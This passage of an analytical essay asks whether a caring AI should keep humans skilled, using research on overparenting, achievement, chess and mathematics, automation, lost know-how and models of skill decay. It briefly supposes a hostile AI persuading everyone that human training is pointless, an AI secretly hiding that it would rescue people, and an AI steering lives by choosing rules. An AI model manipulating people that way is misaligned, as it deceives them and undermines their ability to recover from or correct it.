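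Research on older children covers more of their lives but gives weaker evidence about causes. Psychologists call it "overparenting" when parents handle problems their children could manage themselves, such as arguing with a university about a grade. *Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024), a meta-analysis of studies of young adults, found that overparenting was associated with more anxiety and depression, and with less confidence, self-control and success in adapting to academic work.

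Most research on overparenting uses surveys, which can't show whether the parenting or the child's problems came first. Anxious teenagers may lead their parents to step in more, anxious parents may pass on anxiety through their genes, and unhappy students may describe their parents more harshly. Overparenting also mixes help with control. If the damage comes from parents imposing their own plans, which Ellerman would call overriding help, an AI that only did what people asked might not cause it. Leonard's experiments are more relevant to undercutting help, but they don't show the effects of years of such help.

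### Where the comparison with parents is weakest

As children grow, they catch up with their parents, so letting them do things themselves leads to worse results for only a few years. By sixteen a girl may cook about as well as her father, so dinner is no worse when she makes it. Humans may never catch up with a caring AI in this way. If the AI will always be better at surgery than any person, then every operation by a human surgeon puts the patient at extra risk, even a hundred years from now.

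A carer can reasonably aim at someone's independence without expecting them to become its equal. Gopnik's clearest examples of care include a mother with a severely disabled child, and music teachers often know that a pupil will never play as well as they do. Such carers succeed if the other person can do more than before. People need not match the AI, then, but they would still do some tasks worse than it would. The AI could limit the harm by leaving people tasks where a poor result mainly affects the person trying, such as cooking or painting, roughly as parents do when they let a toddler pour his own juice. It would be much harder to justify letting a human surgeon practise on patients the AI could have treated.

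Adults aren't children, either. A parent may insist that a six-year-old learn to read, but it would be insulting to make a fifty-year-old woman do her own tax return to improve her character. Kant thought a government that treated its citizens like children was the greatest despotism imaginable. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends that people raise AI through "autonomy-supporting parenting", which begins with strong guidance and gradually hands over decisions. It makes little sense for AI to raise adults this way, since they already have the right to make their own decisions and would first have to give it up.

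Gopnik's account suggests a reply, because carers already look after adults without treating them as children. A therapist helps patients form desires that may be very different from the therapist's own. Someone looking after an ageing father takes some responsibility for him while respecting his independence. But a therapist's patients usually come because they want to change, whereas the woman with the tax return just wants it done. Helping her pursue her own goals may mean doing it for her so that she has the evening free. A caring AI could offer to teach her and make sure she was able to take the job back later. If she said no, respect for her autonomy would count against making her learn.

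Parents also prepare children for a world that needs their skills. Gopnik notes that older hunters in forager societies teach the young even though teaching makes them less productive. Few parents in modern cities teach their children to hunt or spin wool, and people don't consider this neglect. By the same standard, parents who expected machines to do all the work would have little reason to teach their children any of it.

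Carers would still have reason to teach people how to keep a friend, apologise and make up their own minds, because people would need these abilities with or without AI. Christian's demand that care should leave people able to look after each other would still apply too. But it is harder to explain through care alone why people should stay able to farm or perform surgery.

Another difference is that parents have little control over the world their children will enter, while a caring AI would largely determine which jobs people still needed to do, by taking over the rest. If nobody needed farmers only because the AI had taken over the farms, it couldn't use that as an excuse for leaving people unable to farm. But this doesn't give it a reason to leave the farming to people in the first place.

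## The view that competence and achievement matter for themselves

Some philosophers think that doing a difficult thing well makes a person's life better, whether or not anyone needs the result. If they are right, a caring AI that took over the farms would take something good out of farmers' lives, even if the harvests improved and nobody went hungry. The AI would then have a reason to leave some of the work to people, a reason the comparison with parents doesn't easily provide.

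### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A woman floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would feel as though she were writing a great novel and wouldn't know she was in the tank. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel, and want to actually write the novel. He was arguing against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it.

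Most people refuse to enter the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% refused in a survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers and 71% in another by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey had ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

People may also refuse to enter the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story, asking people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. When their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay. Half preferred to stay even when they would wake up as a millionaire in Monaco. If people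 cared a great deal about reality, more of them should have left for Monaco. De Brigard defended this view again in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

The reversed story is also biased, because the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side by asking 82 people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. About 55% recommended the machine. But Boris would enjoy himself far more in the machine, so people who valued reality could still have recommended the machine for the pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made Boris's two possible lives equally happy, and 73 out of 81 people chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Boris would lose no happiness by living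 in reality, so even a slight preference for it could have produced this result. The surveys suggest that most people value reality to some degree and that many would give it up for enough pleasure.

A caring AI would differ from the experience machine because the houses it built and the diseases it cured would be real. It would be more like Nozick's result machine, which produces in the real world whatever its user would have produced. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them. None of these surveys tested that worry. A preference for reality is weak evidence that people should do things themselves, since someone may much prefer a real garden to an imaginary one without caring who weeds it.

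### Hurka and Bradford on achievement

The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues for the value of skill. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he argues that a good life develops the capacities that make people human, which he takes to be their physical powers and their ability to reason about what to believe and do. He thinks an aim is worth more if it extends over more time and more people, and if reaching it means coordinating many smaller aims. A chess player who gives up a knight to trap the king ten moves later is reasoning in a more organised way than one who takes any undefended piece. Someone whose AI planned every step of his life might get everything he aimed at while doing hardly any of this reasoning.

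Hurka's theory would give a caring AI a reason to protect competence even in people who would be just as happy without it. But it isn't obvious why a capacity should be good for people just because it is part of human nature, since humans are also unusually good at planning elaborate frauds. In his 2006 article *Games and the Good*, Hurka relies less on human nature and more on the idea that difficult things are worth doing, which many people accept without any theory.

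Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. A process is difficult if it takes enough effort from the person carrying it out. The person causes the product competently if she understands well enough how her actions bring it about. A chemist who works for years and then discovers a drug by spilling something has made the effort, but she didn't cause the discovery competently. A man who asks an AI for a bridge gets one without the effort or the understanding. In Bradford's account the product can be worthless, so a difficult climb can be an achievement even if there is nothing useful at the top.

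She measures difficulty by the effort a particular person has to make, so a better machine doesn't make anyone's achievement smaller. The nursing-home resident who struggles to button his own shirt has achieved something, even if his carer or an AI could do it easily.

If difficulty is good, though, it seems that the carer should give the resident smaller buttons. The easy answer in ordinary life is that he has better uses for his effort, such as getting to the garden before lunch. That answer gets weaker as an AI takes over everything else he might have put his effort into. Practice creates another problem, because it makes things easier. A senior surgeon may remove an appendix with little strain while a trainee struggles through the same operation, but it would be odd to conclude that the trainee has achieved more. That conclusion might also give an AI trying to maximize people's achievement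 a reason to keep them all beginners. One can avoid it by counting the surgeon's years of training as part of her process.

### Games in a world without work

If achievements don't need useful products, people could still achieve things by playing games after machines had taken over all the useful work. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his full definition, the players aim at some state of affairs that they can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. They use only the means that the rules allow, and the rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole, in favour of less efficient ones. The players accept the rules because doing so makes the game possible.

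Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people want, nobody is unhappy, and computers already hold all knowledge. He argued that people there would have nothing left to do except play games. One inhabitant takes up carpentry although he could have any house he asked for. He chooses an inefficient way to get a house because he wants to build it, so by Suits's definition he is playing a game. Suits thought such a life was ideal, but he gave his main character, a philosophical grasshopper, a vision of how it might end. The people find out that all their work has been a game, decide that life isn't worth living unless they are doing something useful, and vanish.

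John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, thinks something like this loss has already begun in the workplace. In a 2021 article, he and Sven Nyholm describe "achievement gaps", which open when a machine's contribution to a result grows and the worker's shrinks. A doctor who passes on a machine's diagnosis may help her patient more than ever but have less to be proud of. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher recommends a "virtual utopia", in which people turn to games and other low-stakes pursuits rather than holding on to their jobs. It doesn't require headsets, so a chess club would count. Danaher thinks people there could still develop skills, make friends and behave well or badly towards each other, whereas the woman in Nozick's tank only believes she does these things.

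Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, doubts that leisure would be so easy to protect. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he separates shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which most other effort has no practical point either. Someone without a job might plan to keep fit, study history and bring up her children. But if a pill made her fit, a device gave her the knowledge directly and a robot was better with the children, she would have no practical reason to do any of it herself. Bostrom proposes that people adopt aims that include their own effort, such as winning a golf tournament by their own skill, which a robot can't do for them.

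People might find it hard to care about an aim they had invented and could drop at any time. Other people can make such aims harder to drop. If a man's friend wants a scarf that he has knitted himself, no machine can supply it, and he can't cancel her wish. Bostrom expects customs and traditions to create many purposes of this kind. People would then still need one another, which partly answers the complaint that people in the Culture novels feel useless.

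### Chess, Go and mathematics

People have kept playing chess even though machines have been better at it for a generation. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat his successors. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and tournament organisers search players for hidden devices to keep the contest between humans.

Go players have also improved since DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues of more than five million moves by professionals found that they made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best player, there was an opponent nobody could defeat. He was as skilled as before and the game was just as hard, but he had wanted to be the best.

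Chess is an easy case because nobody needs its results the way people need a cure for a disease. Mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians want to find things out and other people use what they find. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, released a declaration. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

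The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They often give students problems to develop their skills, much as a piano teacher sets a study. They also fear that if companies produce proofs faster than anyone can absorb them, older mathematicians will stop passing their ideas on to younger ones. Their argument resembles Bradford's in treating the product as worth less without the process, but it is only partly an argument that understanding matters for itself. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, calls understanding part of what makes life meaningful, and adds that people who lack it can't work out which questions they need answered.

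Mathematicians could respond to AI as chess players did, and go on proving theorems because they enjoy it. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) partly agree, because a game has a point besides winning. Their example is Twister, which hardly anyone plays to win. But they think mathematicians have no reason to retreat to enjoyment, because mathematics isn't a game that a machine can finish. A computer can verify every step of a proof while nobody understands why the theorem is true. People would still have to find a proof they could understand, along with new concepts and better questions. This defence depends on AI being worse at explaining than at proving, and a caring AI would presumably explain very well.

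In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) describes what a person can gain from working on a problem that someone else has already solved. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case two centuries before. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and noticed a pattern. He never got near a proof, but he says that when he later learned about such sequences at school, he understood them far better than he otherwise would have. His example supports the idea that people can benefit from difficulty they choose, since he learned from the problem even though Euler had already solved it. But he was hoping to solve a famous open problem, and a child who could ask an AI for the answer might never start.

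Gowers didn't sign, partly because some mathematicians, himself included, care about solving problems at least as much as about understanding. One of them is Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, who most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that an AI has already proved. Plus Magazine (2026) reported that in his prize lecture, Tsimerman predicted AI would soon surpass people at conjectures and definitions too, and said it was all right to grieve for the version of mathematics that would be lost.

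Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind sees less to grieve for. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and that nobody mourns it now that satellites do the job. He is surely right about sailors, who wanted to know where they were, but the comparison doesn't fit mathematicians who wanted to do the work itself.

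Mathematicians also can't protect that work as chess players can. A tournament can ban computers, and what computers do elsewhere doesn't affect its games. Anyone can work on an open problem, though, and it stops being open once someone publishes a proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that anyone with access to the models can now aim them at famous problems, so restraint by the AI companies wouldn't be enough. Mathematicians can still choose difficulty to learn or enjoy themselves, much as Gowers did at eleven. But to discover something nobody knew, they need everyone else, including any caring AI, not to discover it first.

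### The million-dollar gift

Yudkowsky asks how an AI could help people without making their efforts pointless. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he describes two dangers of help from a much stronger being. The help can break the connection between people's choices and what happens to them. It can also be so dependable that people stop trying, as some children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds do.

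He explains the broken connection with an example about money. Suppose an AI wants a baker to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it hands her $250 and leaves. She seems to have made 99.975% of the money, but if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. She ends up with the larger of *e* and $1,000,000, where *e* is her own earnings. If the AI instead gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, she ends up with $1,000,000 + *e*.

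| Baker's own earnings | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

With the top-up, a year of hard work that earns $999,750 leaves her exactly as rich as a year in bed. The same work leaves her $999,750 richer with the flat gift, because every dollar she earns adds to her total. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI that gives the flat gift has interfered less with her life, even though its gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250 top-up she would get after that year of work.

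In his version, however, the AI gives the baker the $250 before she starts work. If she then spent the year in bed, she would have only $250, so her choices still seem to matter. He answers that the AI based the gift on a forecast of her choice, and would have given a million dollars to a baker who was going to stay in bed. He compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to take that box and leave another behind. Philosophers disagree about whether the player should treat the contents as already fixed. The AI can avoid the puzzle by waiting until the end of the year and then making up any shortfall, since the formula then applies without any forecasting.

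A reader of the essay objected that the baker's choices still matter a good deal, since they determine whether she gets rich by working or by being idle. Bradford's definition supports this objection. The baker who earned $999,750 did something difficult and understood how she did it, and the AI's top-up, which she never needed, doesn't make that achievement any less hers. But her choices no longer affect how much money she has, so she loses a large part of her reason for getting up at four in the morning.

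Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which the AI gives her the flat million because it wants her to have exactly $1,999,750 and has worked out that this gift will get her there. The gift and the total are the same as before, but if she had been going to earn less, the AI would have given her more. Her bank statement wouldn't show the difference, because it depends on what the AI would have done if she had behaved differently. Another reader suggested judging an AI's help by what it would have done in such cases, without worrying about the details of how it thinks. This seems right, and some researchers have tried to build a related idea into AI by rewarding it for increasing what people can bring about.

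The flat gift does less to address the other danger. A second million is worth less to most people than the first, so the baker may well decide not to work. An AI could keep her working by hiding that it would rescue her, but Yudkowsky wants people to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. The philosopher Toby Ord asked him whether two people in identical brain states could be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky replied that they could, because by "fun" he meant what is worth having, which can depend on facts outside a person's head. Nozick's machine raises the same issue, and a hedonist would see nothing wrong with the AI's secret as long as the baker never found out.

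The example also doesn't apply to everything an AI might provide. Yudkowsky says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the AI found the cure. A patient gains nothing if the AI holds back so that a person can find it instead.

### A world with better rules

*Free to Optimize* ends by proposing that an AI should improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. Yudkowsky takes the idea from law. Courts follow earlier decisions even when today's judges might do better, because people can only plan if they know what the law will be. Gravity is also predictable. It makes no exceptions, so engineers learn how it works and design aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying for them to be spared. People would treat an AI that considered their troubles case by case as a god and petition it. But if it made the world safer through stable rules they understood,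 they could learn to use those rules for their own purposes. The flat gift is a simple rule of this kind.

One reader doubted that better rules could be simple. "Nobody dies in a fall" is easy to say, but something very intelligent would have to enforce it, and people might end up living under the decisions of an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that people need to understand only the rules, even if a strange process produced them. People can often predict what a judge will do, though a judge's brain is far more complicated than the equations of physics. He also thought an AI that understood humans could make comprehensibility one of its aims.

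Another reader wrote that he would lose all motivation if he knew that someone had made the rules easier, and that he wanted fundamental choices, "not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up." People who grew up with vaccines and clean water don't seem to lack motivation. His complaint about the scheme is harder to answer. An AI that could predict people well enough would know how each life would turn out under each set of rules, so it could choose the lives by choosing the rules. This would be a larger version of what the AI did when it wanted the baker to have exactly $1,999,750. To avoid this, the AI would have to choose rules without working out the consequences for particular people, and people would have to trust that it had chosen them that way.

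Stable rules also leave people unprotected in situations the rules don't cover. If a child misjudges a river and there is no rule about rivers, an AI that keeps to the rules will let her drown, even though it could easily save her. It could add rules about children and rivers, roofs, frozen ponds and old wells, but there would soon be too many for anyone to remember, which is Yudkowsky's own complaint about modern law.

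## The view that human skill is insurance against AI failure

People who don't value human achievement may still want some people to be able to run a waterworks without AI. An AI that runs essential services might break down, its makers might withdraw it, or it might turn hostile. Restoring the services would then require people who can work without it, and training them takes years. A country therefore has to train them before any failure, while the AI is working well and they seem unnecessary.

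Such people, together with their tools and written knowledge, make up a society's *recovery capacity*, its means of restoring essential systems if AI failed. Even an AI that cared about people would have a reason to maintain this capacity, because a solar storm could still wreck its data centres.

### Failures that leave something to recover

The value of this insurance depends on what a failure leaves intact. After a software fault the pumps and pipes are still there, and a skilled crew might have them running within days. Withdrawing the AI is similar, but skill also matters before the shutdown, because people who found signs that the AI's aims were drifting could safely switch it off only if they could manage without it for a while. A hostile AI far cleverer than people would be much harder to insure against. It could foresee what the trained crews would do, and it might begin by persuading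 everyone that training was a waste of time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a measure of this: the probability that a civilization-scale AI catastrophe, if one occurs, stops short of extinction, permanent collapse or permanent loss of control. This probability can fall even as people become safer. Suppose the chance of a recoverable catastrophe this century is 8% and the chance of an unrecoverable one is 2%, so 80% of catastrophes would be recoverable. If better safeguards cut these chances to 2% and 1%, the recoverable share would fall to two-thirds, even though the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe had halved. A government that judged its safeguards by this measure alone would wrongly conclude that they had made things worse.

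### Operators and pilots

Engineers faced the problem of out-of-practice human backups long before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants that run automatically but keep an operator to take over in emergencies. A practised operator can bring the plant's output to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. An operator who has only watched for years tends to overshoot, which makes the output swing back and forth, and can't easily tell whether a fault or their own adjustments are causing the swings. Operators also have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

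In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noticed that early automated plants hid the loss of manual skill, because their operators had learned the work by hand and later ones would not have. At one plant she knew of, night-shift operators switched to manual control unless managers stayed on site. She also thought an operator could not properly check a computer's decisions if it had been installed because it made better decisions than he did. The same would be true of anyone supervising a caring AI.

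Airline pilots are a good test, since they use automation for most of each flight and have to take over if it fails. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automatic systems one at a time. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, though few practised without any aids. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 navigated without a significant error. When an instrument gave a false heading, six followed it off course.

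Hand-flying skill suffers too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who fly only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience. Pilots may not notice the decline. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence but believed they were still highly skilled.

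None of these studies followed the same pilots through their careers, so they are better evidence that pilots' skills are weak than that those skills have declined. But weak skills can have serious consequences. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The crew stalled the aircraft and all 228 people on board died. The European regulator, EASA, now advises airlines to balance automation against keeping up manual flying, but doesn't require it. Pilots still take off, land and train regularly. If a caring AI flew every aeroplane, they would have nothing to practise on unless it reserved some flying for them.

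### How know-how disappears

Much practical skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people can't fully put into words. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None of them succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

The American nuclear weapons programme lost some knowledge of this kind. Fogbank is a classified material used in certain warheads, which a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making in 1989. About a decade later, the government needed more of it to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records remained and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new facility and reconstructed the process, but the product wasn't right. The Los Alamos laboratory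 later explained that Fogbank depended on an impurity in one of the original raw materials, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written this down.

The programme relearned how to make Fogbank after years of delay, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. It had working laboratories, some surviving records and a superpower's budget, and it was remaking only one material. A country that had handed everything to AI might have to recover thousands of processes at once.

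Ordinary companies can lose know-how in the same way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that the path to expertise may disappear when AI takes over the junior jobs where experts learn. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), the loss may stay hidden for years, because output holds up until something breaks and nobody understands why the system was built as it was. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that switching the AI off doesn't bring the skill back. For this reason, *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) calls a manual fallback "fictional" if the people meant to run it have left or lost their skill, even if it is well documented.

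### Henrich's model of small groups

A group that is too small can also lose a skill its members still practise and teach. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this in 2004. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Copying is imperfect, so the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by an amount *α*. Results also vary through luck and experiment, with a spread measured by *β*, so a learner occasionally becomes better than the teacher.

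Henrich used a distribution with a long upper tail, called the Gumbel distribution. Its average lies above its most common value by *βε*, where *ε* is a constant of about 0.577. If the teacher's skill is *z*, the average learner therefore reaches *z* − *α* + *βε*. The best of *N* learners does better still, by *β* ln *N* on average, because a larger group has more chances of an exceptional result. The next generation copies that best learner. From one generation to the next, the best person's skill therefore changes by

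−*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*).

The group's average skill stays a fixed distance below the best, so it changes by the same amount. Setting the change to zero gives the critical population:

*N\** = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*).

Skill declines in each generation if the group has fewer than *N\** learners, and grows if it has more. This critical number rises steeply for skills that are hard to copy. If *α* is 5 times *β*, about 83 learners are enough. If it is 7 times *β*, the group needs about 616, and if it is 9 times *β*, about 4,550.

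Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that its people later stopped making bone tools and eating fish, and when Europeans arrived, their toolkit was much simpler than those on the mainland. Henrich argued that a population of a few thousand was too small to sustain the more complicated skills. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the simpler tools may have suited Tasmanian conditions, and he doubted that learners copy only the best person. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support the link between population size and complex technology. Tasmania is weak evidence for the model, but the model has some experimental support. In a 2013 study by Maxime Derex and colleagues, larger groups were better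 at preserving a complicated design in a computer game.

If the model is even roughly right, the number of people who learn a skill matters, rather than the number alive. A world of eight billion people with fifty practising toolmakers would count as a population of fifty. Good teachers and simulators would reduce *α*, though, and a caring AI could provide both.

### Models of sudden dependence

Some researchers think dependence could arrive abruptly. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, proposed a model in March 2026 that follows two quantities between 0 and 1, human skill *H* and the share of work people delegate to AI, *D*. With simpler letters for the constants, skill changes over time at the rate

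*a*(*H* + *r*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*.

The first part is learning. It happens only on the work people still do, slows as they approach mastery, and depends on how much they already know. The small number *r*, set at 0.01, lets them learn something from almost nothing. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Delegation changes at the rate

*g*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *sD*²(1 − *D*),

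where *K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others do.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation. They rated an AI by dividing its test scores by those of human experts. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI was rated below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at a rating of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. GPT-4 was rated 0.86 in March 2023, so if the model is right, AI passed the level at which human skill drops sharply years ago.

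The threshold seems to depend heavily on people's initial skill. The simulated people start with skill of about 0.8, so an AI rated 0.9 already does better than nearly all of them. When Park and colleagues instead start the equations at 0.95, with almost no delegation and no random variation, skill stays close to 1 for every AI rated below 1. For AIs rated above 1, the equations lead to complete dependence whatever people's initial skill. A caring AI would be far above 1, so the exact threshold hardly matters to what it owes people. Much more depends on the assumption that people delegate whatever a machine does better, and chess players are a clear exception to it.

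The best-supported part of the model is that unused skills decay. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates for school exams, colonoscopy, navigation and flying, but they based each rate on a single number, so the model was bound to fit. For flying, they treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of skill over twenty years. The percentage matches a result from Casner's study, in which 6 of 16 pilots, tested once, flew the wrong heading. The model also fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, but other changes in those countries could explain the scores. Nobody has measured the strength of social pressure or observed a sudden collapse, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis.

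They also say that recovery would be extremely slow, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice. Their own equation doesn't support this. They estimate that people would take about 2,000 time units to climb from no skill to half of full skill after the AI has gone, but this estimate leaves out that learning speeds up once people know something. Solving the equation with their values gives about 92 units. By comparison, skill takes about 69 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 under complete delegation. In this model, people who gave up the AI would recover about as fast as they had declined.

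With an AI rated 0.90, people who follow the advice to do 20% of tasks without AI still lose most of their skill. The practice raises their final skill by 92%, from 0.159 to 0.305, but they need to do 40% of tasks unaided to finish above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient. Having the AI fail a quarter of the time helps by a similar amount, because people have to practise during each failure. Bainbridge had already warned against staging failures because operators would stop trusting the system, a problem that announced drills avoid.

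In the model in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026), whether people keep a skill depends mainly on how available a tool is, not how capable it is. Well-trained people keep their skill until availability reaches about 0.87, but once they lose it, availability has to fall below about 0.38 before they regain it. People who never learned the skill become dependent at about 0.38. Prior training therefore protects people, but only if they can work out how the tool does its job, as they can with a map but not with a satnav. Krakauer rates the evidence that unused skills decay as strong, and the evidence for two stable states, skilled and dependent, as indirect.

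*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) allows AI to both help and harm two human capacities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. In one version, AI weakens people's reasoning by an amount *n* but makes their reasoning build knowledge more effectively, by an amount *p*. Both decline if *p* is smaller than *n*. Knowledge rises while reasoning falls if *p* is between *n* and about 1.89*n*, and both rise if *p* is larger still. Jolakoski and colleagues chose *n* and *p* rather than measuring them, so their model doesn't predict which outcome will happen. Park's model can't produce the improvement because it leaves out any way for AI use to build a skill.

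The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) find another threshold in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, if AI advice becomes accurate enough and people readily stop making an effort, shared general knowledge can eventually vanish. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how readily people would stop, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics, so that assumption looks wrong.

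### Rebuilding after a collapse

Research on rebuilding after disasters is fairly hopeful. Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that civilizational collapse was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, even if most people died. Survivors could live for a time on stored food and goods while they relearned how to produce their own. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also thought survivors would probably rebuild industry, though he worried they might run short of easily mined coal. Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) collects instructions they could use, such as how to make soap and glass.

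These arguments start from today's world, in which hundreds of millions of people farm for a living. After a century of full dependence, there might be no farmers to learn from. An AI failure could be easier to recover from than a nuclear war in that it might leave every building, machine and seed store intact. But everyone would still be alive and need food, and a city's whole population would empty its warehouses in weeks, whereas a small number of survivors could live on them for years. Skilled people would be most valuable in those weeks, when there would be no time to train anyone.

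### An illustration: a reserve for the power grid

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, switched the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do so because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

The table below estimates how many people a country might need for this if AI ran its whole grid. The numbers are invented, but they show what determines the size of the reserve.

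| Requirement | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Posts to fill at any hour | Control rooms, substations and repair crews | 200 |
| Cover day and night | Five crews | 1,000 |
| Allowance for absence | 20% are ill or out of reach: 1,000 ÷ 0.8 | 1,250 |
| Allowance for lost skill | 80% would pass a surprise test: 1,250 ÷ 0.8 | 1,563 |
| Trainees | Five years of training for a 25-year career: 1,563 ÷ 25 × 5 | 313 |

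The total is 1,876. If the reserve skipped its drills and only 40% could pass the test, the country would need 3,125 qualified people instead of 1,563, so drills can partly make up for having fewer qualified people. In Henrich's model, 1,563 people could sustain a skill whose *α* is 7 times its *β*, but not one whose *α* is 9 times its *β*.

If the reserve's qualified members practised one day in five and its trainees worked full time, it would take the equivalent of about 626 full-time workers, or one for every 80,000 people in a country of 50 million. A hundred services of the same size would need about one person in 800. On the insurance argument, a caring AI therefore has a strong reason to keep a small minority skilled, but very little reason to make everybody else learn anything difficult.

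The illustration leaves out the links between services. Grid crews need fuel, telephones and food, and the people who supply those need electricity. The reserves for different services would have to practise together, or each might rely on a service that had already failed.

### Archives and backup AI

Storing knowledge takes less work than keeping people in practice. Fogbank shows the limits of written records, but a caring AI could make far better ones. It could film every step, build simulators, and test its instructions on beginners to see where they make mistakes. This would shorten training after a failure, perhaps by a lot. In Forster's story, the Machine's designers left full directions, but people still died because nobody had mastered the whole Machine. An archive is most useful for skills that people could take a few years to recover, such as making microchips, and least useful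 for skills needed within days, such as running a water supply.

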